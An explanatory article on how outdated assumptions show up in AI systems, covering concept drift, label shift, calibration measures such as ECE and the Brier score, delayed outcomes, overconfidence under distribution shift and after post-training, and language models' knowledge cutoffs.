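# How outdated assumptions show in an AI system's outputs, and how operators can detect them

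## Outdated assumptions, distribution shift and calibration

An outdated assumption is something an AI system treats as true that was true when the system learned it but no longer is. It may be a fact (who holds an office), a relationship (how income predicts default), an interface (which button submits a form) or a physical parameter (how well a tyre grips the road). A system with an outdated assumption rarely stops working. It often keeps producing answers in the same format and tone, with the same stated confidence, so operators have to find the fault from other signs. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have studied the problem under several names.

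Suppose a courier firm operates on both banks of a river. Its model takes two addresses, the hour and the weekday, and outputs the probability that a van will arrive within the promised hour. Engineers fitted the model to two years of trips. For 1,000 ordinary trips it outputs 0.9 each time, and 900 vans arrive on time. Then the city closes the bridge. None of the model's inputs cover bridges, and nobody updates it. For the same addresses and hours it still outputs 0.9, but now only 700 of 1,000 vans arrive on time.

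The outdated assumption here is that vans can cross the river. It was implicit in two years of travel times, and nobody wrote it down. The closure is also a silent change, meaning that the system gets no error message or other signal when it happens.

### Which part of the data has changed

Here x stands for the inputs (addresses, hour, weekday) and y for the outcome (on time or late). P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y) is how often each outcome occurs. The courier's model estimates P(y | x), read "P of y given x", which is how likely each outcome is for a given input. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it now receives.

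In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the courier signs up a chain of restaurants and its evening trips double, but a given evening trip takes as long as before. If the model's estimates for evening trips were accurate before, they still are. But they may have been poor all along if the training data included few evening trips, in which case the errors become more frequent.

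In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the right answer for a given input is different even if the inputs look the same. The bridge closure is one example. Another is a change in tax law, after which the same taxpayer may no longer count as compliant (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, *Characterizing Concept Drift*, 2015). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes how certain patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia could, after 2020, be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia.

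Outcomes can also become more or less common. This is called label shift when P(y) changes but P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. More people have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. August's low rate is still built into the classifier, so it will lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true January rate is above 5%.

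As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough, and 10% of other patients do. If 1 patient in 100 has pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a coughing patient about an 8% chance of having it (0.009 divided by 0.009 + 0.099). If 1 in 10 has it, the chance is 50% (0.09 divided by 0.09 + 0.09). The odds of pneumonia rise elevenfold both in the population and for the coughing patient. Label shift can therefore change P(y | x) as well, and a system that still uses the old base rate will give the wrong probability for the coughing patient.

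Webb and colleagues point out that these categories necessarily overlap, because P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y | x) changes too. They use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, including covariate shift. The narrower sense given above is more useful for finding outdated assumptions, because only a change in P(y | x) makes a formerly right answer wrong. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of how engineers monitor machine learning, similarly distinguishes drift in inputs or predictions, which may be benign, from concept drift, which usually degrades performance and is hard to detect.

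The pneumonia classifier's positive rate rose from 0.1% to 5%, and anyone who plotted its outputs would have noticed. The courier's model shows no such sign, because its inputs and outputs stayed the same after the bridge closed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the general case, in which the data have the same distribution before and after the change if the outcomes are left out. A drift test that uses only addresses and hours therefore can't detect the bridge closure.

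The closure affects only some trips. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 trips stay on one bank and 250 cross the river. After the closure, 675 of the 750 still arrive on time (90%), but only 25 of the 250 do (10%). The overall figure of 700 doesn't show that the model is as accurate as before for three quarters of the trips and almost always wrong for the rest. Webb and colleagues use the term "subconcept drift" for a change in P(y | x) that affects only some inputs.

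### Lasting changes and passing ones

The same bridge also closes one Sunday a year for a half-marathon. That morning's trip records look just like those from the first morning of a permanent closure, but the firm should react quite differently. A permanent closure is a structural change, meaning a lasting shift in how the world works, while the race is a passing disturbance, and the old model becomes right again when it ends.

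Webb and colleagues use the term "blip drift" for a short period in which a different pattern replaces the usual one. Their example is Cyber Monday, when an online shop's sales differ from those of almost every other day. They distinguish a blip from an outlier, which is a single unusual case, whereas *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) treats the two as much the same and notes that drift methods usually deal only with permanent change. Ignoring a true blip does little harm, and a system that adapts to one may lose accuracy afterwards if it cannot tell that the blip has ended and restore the old model. But a system that mistakes a lasting change for a blip keeps its outdated assumption while it waits for the change to pass.

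*Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) calls duration critical for telling a fault from concept drift, but nobody knows the duration when a change first appears. Webb and colleagues define a blip as having a maximum length, but they don't fix its value because it depends on the domain. The courier would learn how long the change will last sooner from the city's roadworks notice than from any amount of trip data.

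Some changes happen gradually and have no clear start date. Webb and colleagues mention card fraud, where the types of fraud shift as customers receive cards with new chips, one customer at a time. Other changes recur regularly. Winter slows vans every year, so a model whose data include a few winters has no outdated assumption about snow.

### Calibration and its measures

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than the observed frequency of being right. The courier's model was well calibrated before the closure, at least for these trips, and is overconfident by 0.20 after it.

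To check a real system, an analyst can draw a reliability diagram by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and plotting the share that were correct in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence moves points below it. The courier's single point drops from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.7). The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few cases.

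Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in bin) × |share right − average confidence|

With every trip in one bin, the courier's ECE goes from 0 to |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is now usually the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version sums over both classes and ranges from 0 to 2, which would double every figure below.) After the closure, 700 trips contribute 0.1² each and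 300 contribute 0.9² each, for a total of 7 + 243 = 250, or 0.25 per trip.

| | Before the closure | After, same model | After, output lowered to 0.7 | After, model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 on one bank, 0.1 across the river |
| On time, of 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

A forecaster who gives every trip a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so by this measure the unchanged model is now no better than that forecaster.

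The last two columns are worth a closer look. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the standard way to break the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between stated and observed frequency, averaged over the bins. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself. For the unchanged model after the closure, reliability is 0.04, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.21. Lowering every output to 0.7 brings both reliability and ECE to zero, but the firm still cannot tell which vans will be late. The refitted model separates the river crossings from the rest and gains 0.12 of resolution, which returns the score to its earlier level. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that a classifier that outputs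 the base rate for every input can have an ECE of zero.

A system can also be wrong without being miscalibrated. Before the closure, each van had a stated 0.9 chance of being on time and 100 in every 1,000 were late, which is the rate a calibrated 0.9 implies. A miscalibrated system can be underconfident too. If the bridge reopens with an extra lane and 970 vans in every 1,000 arrive on time, an output of 0.9 is too low by 0.07. ECE ignores the sign of the error, so it does not distinguish this case from overconfidence of the same size. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, describes a signed measure, calibration in the large, which is the average prediction minus the observed rate. It is +0.20 for the closure and −0.07 for the new lane.

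Both scores can mislead an operator who is looking for change. ECE depends strongly on the number of bins, according to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. If half the predictions in a bin are 0.82, half are 0.98, and 90% of each half come true, the bin's gap is zero even though every prediction is off by 0.08. The Brier score changes with the difficulty of the task. Hoessly calculates that when an event's true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, even a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07, while a forecast error of 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01. A worse Brier score is therefore weak evidence of an outdated assumption until someone has separated the score into its components.

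### Waiting for the outcome

None of these figures can be calculated until somebody knows which vans arrived. Outcome delay is the time between a system's output and when the right answer becomes known. For the courier, it is an hour or two. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists slower cases, including card fraud, which isn't confirmed until a dispute is resolved, and loan default, which shows up months after the decision. Observation windows of 120 days or more are common for fraud models in payment systems, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

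*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) estimates how much a delay in learning outcomes postpones the detection of declining performance. The simulated system handles 300 mental-health cases a day, and an alarm goes off when precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, falls more than 5% below its starting level. When outcomes are known instantly, the alarm goes off shortly after the decline begins. A one-week delay in outcomes postpones the alarm by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for this kind of outcome, the alarm never goes off within the simulated period.

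Delays in recording outcomes can bias the figures as well as postpone them. Suppose that at 10:30 a dispatcher looks up the trips that began at 10:00. The only vans with a recorded arrival are punctual ones, so the on-time rate is 100%, however many of the other vans turn out to be late. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework*, delay postpones the estimate without biasing it if neither the delay nor the selection of which outcomes arrive depends on the model or on the outcome itself.

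One workaround is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. For the courier, that would give 90% on time both before and after the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that this method typically overestimates performance after a change, because it relies on calibration, which concept drift damages. A small number of real outcomes is more useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled cases from the new situation recovered most of the lost calibration.

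### Symptoms and what they are evidence of

Until the outcomes are known, operators have to judge outputs by how they look. The most obvious symptom is the confident outdated answer, as when a language model names a former minister as the current one because the change came after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Spurious coherence is an output that is consistent only because all of it rests on one outdated belief, such as an account of a week's late vans that attributes the delays to driver sickness and football traffic and assumes that the closed bridge is open. Polished incoherence (a descriptive label, not an established term) is fluent text whose parts contradict one another or the current facts, such as a dispatch plan that mentions the closure at the top but sends vans over the bridge further down. A forecast may repeatedly return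 to the level that was normal before the change. Reassurance is a low-risk score, a silent alarm or a report of success that the new situation does not warrant. A software agent or machine controller may also repeat every step of an obsolete procedure in order after the website or machine has changed.

Each of these signs is evidence of an outdated assumption, but not proof. Overconfidence, for example, is common even when nothing has changed. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability. It rained no more than half the time in any band, including the top one, which ran from 80% to 100%. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were overconfident on ordinary test data, although *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. A gap of 0.20 between confidence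 and accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an outdated assumption by itself, but much stronger evidence if the gap was zero last month.

A model that is well calibrated at launch may not stay so. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods on shifted data and found that the traditional practice of correcting a model's probabilities after training is not enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from satellite imagery. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.403 with a correction fitted to clear images, and 0.400 without it. Confidence fails to fall in such cases because of how these models compute it.

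Chance is another possible explanation, depending on the number of trips. If the true rate is still 90%, a batch of 10 trips will have 7 or fewer on time about 7% of the time, so one such batch is little cause for concern. If only 700 out of 1,000 trips are on time, chance can't explain it and something has certainly gone wrong. The cause could still be the half-marathon, a faulty clock in the vans, or another fault that looks the same to the dispatcher.

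## Why confidence stays high after a change

The courier's model still outputs 0.9 after the bridge closure because its output depends only on its inputs and its weights, the numbers engineers fitted in training, and the closure changed neither. Confidence can also stay high when the inputs do change, and in some networks it rises as an input moves further from the training data. In language models, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is another source of overconfidence.

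### When the inputs look the same

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it. Write its output for an input x as f(x). A monitor that sees only inputs and outputs sees pairs (x, f(x)), and the second half of each pair follows from the first. If P(x) is the same before and after a change, these pairs have the same distribution as before, and so does anything an analyst calculates from them. For any statistic T and any threshold t,

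Pr[T(x, f(x)) > t] depends only on P(x) and f.

Pure concept drift changes only P(y | x), which does not appear in the expression. The average confidence, its spread and the share of trips below 0.5 therefore stay the same.

Suppose the courier has an alarm that monitors the model's confidence and goes off by chance on 1 ordinary day in 100. After the closure, it will still go off on 1 day in 100, as long as customers keep ordering the same trips. The firm can make the alarm more sensitive, but this raises the rate of false alarms before the closure by as much as it raises the rate of alarms after it. Random outputs don't help either, because although a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, the random draws don't depend on whether the bridge is open.

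*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument for automated risk decisions and describes the limit as mathematical, so better engineering can't remove it. In its tests, pure concept drift changed none of the substitute metrics in any time window. The proof already guarantees that result, so the tests mainly check the software. The paper also cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, in which detectors without access to outcomes missed changes in P(y | x) unless the inputs changed too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) identifies the same limit.

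The condition on P(x) is strict, and real changes often break it. If customers hear about the closure and stop ordering across the river, the share of river crossings falls from 25%, and a monitor can detect that. But it would detect only a drop in certain orders, which a school holiday could equally explain. An extra input, such as each van's delay on its previous trip, would be a better clue. Each outcome would then become part of a later input, and the closure would show up within hours. So the proof applies to a particular set of recorded inputs, which operators can partly choose.

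### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large class of neural networks, confidence eventually rises as inputs move further from the training data.

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters, and one can treat that difference as a single logit z. The probability of the leading class is then

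p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If a new sensor measures the same object in millimetres instead of centimetres, every input becomes ten times larger. In the simplest network, where the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant added, the logit rises to 20 and the probability to about 0.999999998.

ReLU units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

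Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The points αx lie on a straight ray. Because each region is convex, a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that last region the logit of class k is

α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k holds the weights for class k and a_k is its constant. As α grows, the constants stay where they are, while the class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α. Its probability therefore approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

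Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant that engineers choose after training. With a constant of 2, a logit of 20 becomes 10 and the probability is still 0.99995. A larger constant only raises the logit at which the probability gets close to 1.

Hein and colleagues also tested real networks on images of random noise, looking for the smallest scaling factor that raised confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then trained new networks with a penalty for confidence on noise. For handwritten digits, the factor rose to about 3 × 10^15, which is too large to occur in practice. For CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, it stayed at 9.9.

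The theorem requires inputs with no upper bound. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so most of the scaled images fall outside the valid range. When Hein and colleagues forced them back into it, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on nearly all of them, but no camera would take such pictures. Prices, order volumes and some sensor readings have no upper bound, so the theorem applies more directly to models that use them, unless other software clips or rescales the numbers first.

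Whether a model stays highly confident far from its training data depends on its architecture. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds less the farther the input is from a stored training example. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network's probabilities approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* tested a Gaussian process, which also typically relies on distance to known examples, as the last layer on top of 16 image encoders. Under simulated cloud, it was the least overconfident of the methods with comparable accuracy, but its calibration was worse on clear images.

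### How far confidence falls under ordinary shifts

Most real inputs differ from the old ones, but not drastically. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested such inputs by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to pictures at five strengths each. The right label for each picture stayed the same, so this is covariate shift. The table gives the ECE over the 80 distorted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

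| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. If half of them give 0.95 for "cat" and half give 0.95 for "dog", the average is about 0.5 for each, so disagreement lowers confidence. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help.

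Ensembles have no such advantage when the bridge closes. Ten models fitted to the same two years of trips would all output about 0.9 for the same addresses, because none of them has data from after the closure. Ensembles also did less well on advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced category values at random to imitate the turnover of categories. The median ECE was 0.097 for a single network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 with temperature scaling, so the scaling made calibration worse.

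Newer measurements show the same pattern in a less artificial setting. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data, such as greyhounds for a network that had learned "dog" from terriers. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of four datasets and by 7 to 13 on the fourth. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points, to 64–90%, while accuracy fell to 30–70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2–10 points to 19–28.

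Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on the same three datasets. Lowering every confidence value by the same rule can't fix this, because the answers stay in the same order. An operator who sends the least confident cases to a human would therefore catch fewer of the errors.

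Larger shifts can produce larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55% for uncorrected networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. The paper's correction, designed for covariate shift, often reduced the ECE to below 15%.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. When the data shifted, they became better calibrated or slightly overconfident, whereas older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident.

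This is good news for users of the newer models, but it doesn't necessarily mean their confidence responds well to change. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90. On harder images, its accuracy drops to 0.78 and its confidence to 0.79. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 even though confidence hardly moves. To find out whether confidence tracks a change, an analyst has to compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy, because the calibration error after the change doesn't show how far either one moved.

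### Networks that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) presents a stronger challenge to the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce confident errors. The paper found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards one fixed value, which is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 0.10 for each.

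To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to tell training data from new data. It scores 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it can always tell them apart. Across eight datasets, predictions were closer to the constant when the score was higher. The evidence is better for images than for text. The only text dataset consisted of product reviews, and for the shifted test set the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Confidence is often lower on wrong answers, so this selection may account for some of the drift on that dataset.

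Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the trained weights respond strongly to a fairly small set of patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the final output depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the signal near the last layers to zero and let only the biases through, the output closely matched the best constant prediction. They observed the shrinking signal in small networks and in a larger one trained on ImageNet, and they derived a version of the mechanism for a simplified class of ReLU networks.

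Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions, in which the internal signals were larger and the predictions were further from the constant. One was images of digits that an algorithm had altered to fool the network. The other was photographs of faces with speckled noise, in a network trained to estimate age. Its estimates rose with the noise, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

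The finding is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks because the two involve different kinds of input. Hein and colleagues scaled up an input, and the internal signals grew with it. Sketches and blurred photographs keep ordinary pixel values but contain fewer of the patterns that the weights respond to, so the signals shrink. The signals grew in both exceptions, which fits this explanation.

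Some of Hein and colleagues' own figures do too. Their digit network had an average confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise, but 1.00 on noise that an algorithm had adjusted to raise confidence. Even 0.46 is far above the 0.10 that a complete return to the constant would give, so the drift is often only partial.

Kang and colleagues call the constant the maximally cautious prediction, which is a fair description when the classes are about equally common but less apt for the courier. If 90% of trips in the training data were on time, the constant is 0.9, and a network that drifted all the way to it would output 0.9 for every trip. For a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, the constant is a 99.9% probability of "healthy". A network that drifts towards the constant can therefore predict an outdated base rate with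 high confidence.

Designers can set up training so that the best constant prediction is a safer one. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined.

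How confidence responds depends on what the change does to the inputs. If a bridge closes but orders stay the same, confidence won't change at all. New subtypes of a familiar class will probably lower confidence, but by less than they lower accuracy. Badly blurring a camera image may well make predictions drift towards the class frequencies in the training data, and a change of units that makes the numbers much larger can push a ReLU network towards certainty. All but the first of these are tendencies. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify which properties of a shift determine when the drift occurs and how far it goes.

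### Overconfidence from post-training

A language model starts as a base model, which predicts the next piece of text. Developers then post-train it on example conversations and human preferences so that it follows instructions. Earlier research had found that base models are fairly well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse. But researchers had tested the post-trained models only in a chat format, so the format itself might have caused the difference.

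Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They gave the base versions a plain prompt, and tested the instruction-tuned versions with both a plain prompt and their chat format. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to each of the four answer letters.

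| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
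| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated in every case. On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027, so most of the added error comes from tuning. One possible reason is the reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

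The researchers also tested whether the models are overconfident in their own answers. They put an answer to a question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Then they asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They measured its confidence by the probability of the word "true", by a percentage that the model wrote out, and by a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

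Average confidence was higher for the assistant's answers by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively. Only one of the four options for each question is right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and 198% to 315% when the assistant did.

In this test the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one after another. Three of every four "own" answers were therefore wrong, and the model might never have produced them, which could exaggerate the effect. But the gap remained on questions without listed options, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points depending on how the researchers asked. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, at 8 to 22 points. As an easy remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence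 rating.

In the chat format, the six tuned models had an average ECE of 0.22, slightly higher than the courier's model had after the bridge closure. This figure is a starting point, because none of these experiments involved a change in the world.

Calibration can get worse still on topics that the training data cover thinly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence before and after answering trivia questions in English, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 questions about local events that native speakers had written from Marathi news reports. Before answering, GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error of 0.20 in English, 0.21 in translation and 0.42 on the local questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.07, 0.12 and 0.38. When the models rated their confidence after answering, the error on the local questions fell to 0.29 and 0.26,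 which was still worse than for English trivia. Kale warns that the question sets differ in more than locality, so locality alone may not explain the gap.

Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers from the study by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after. This may be partly because the category was defined to include only inventions that the model presented confidently. The local events had all been in the news before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the test covers poorly documented facts rather than outdated ones.

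## Outdated facts stated with confidence

If you ask Llama 2, a language model from 2023, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it names Tom Wolf. Wolf was still governor in September 2022, when the model's training data ended, but Josh Shapiro has since replaced him. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) collects hundreds of outdated answers from Llama 2 and five other models.

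The simplest cause is the knowledge cutoff, after which the model has no training data. A model can also give an outdated answer about a change that came before its cutoff if its training data contain much more text from before the change than from after it. A chatbot with web search can still give an outdated answer if it doesn't search or if it uses an old result.

### Declared and measured cutoffs

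Developers often publish a cutoff date, but a single date doesn't show how much a model learned about the months before it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measures this with questions about events from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers kept 1,713 whose answers they considered unpredictable before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. The same language model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find the dates when the average dropped abruptly.

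| Model | Cutoff given by developer | Cutoff given by the model | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
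| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |

GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its declared cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable, and four of these five models gave a date at least three months away from the last measured drop. The last column also matters, because a model that declines to answer doesn't give an outdated answer. After its drop, GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two thirds of the questions.

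Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different stages of training. However, the scores of eleven models from nine developers first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. These early drops probably have a common cause, such as shared web data or a change in the difficulty of the questions, so they are weak evidence about how any one developer trained its model.

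A model's knowledge can also extend past its declared cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month up to September 2026. It defines a model's boundary as the first month in which accuracy has dropped to the lower level seen in later months. GPT-6 Astra has a declared cutoff of 30 April 2026 and a boundary of June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same boundary but a declared cutoff of 16 February. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary matches the developer's main declared date.

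Developers also mean different things by "cutoff". Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The measured boundary is February, but this estimate is imprecise because the model's accuracy was only 37% in January, compared with 25% for guessing. A model's knowledge can also decline gradually. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and levelled out only in June 2026, so its answers about the months in between are less reliable, even though those months precede its declared cutoff.

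Li and colleagues also asked models for companies' quarterly earnings and required them to give a number every time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right, within a small margin, for 87% of results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after its boundary. Because some of the later questions were harder, the researchers subtracted the change in an older model's score on the same questions, which left a drop of 47 percentage points.

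### When old text outweighs new text

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year occurs after the word "In" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data run to 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. When the researchers had the base models complete sentences about the current year, the average answer was between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage. After instruction tuning on conversations in which 2023 was the most common year, the models always answered 2023.

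The verb tenses that the same base models use point to a much later year. After "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was", while after a future year it is more likely to continue with "will" or "is". The first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future is an estimate of the cutoff. Across 13 base models, this estimate differed from the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based on how well a model predicts dated text.

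A model can therefore contain recent information and still give an older answer by default. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, a public database, including changes of head of state, chief executive and football coach. For each change, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new holders' names, first after a question without a date and then after one that specified a date in the new holder's term.

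A case counts as a conflict if the model favours the old name when the question has no date but the new name when the question includes one. The new name must also be probable enough after the question with a date to show that the model has learned it. By this test, 4% to 10% of the changes a model had learned were conflicts.

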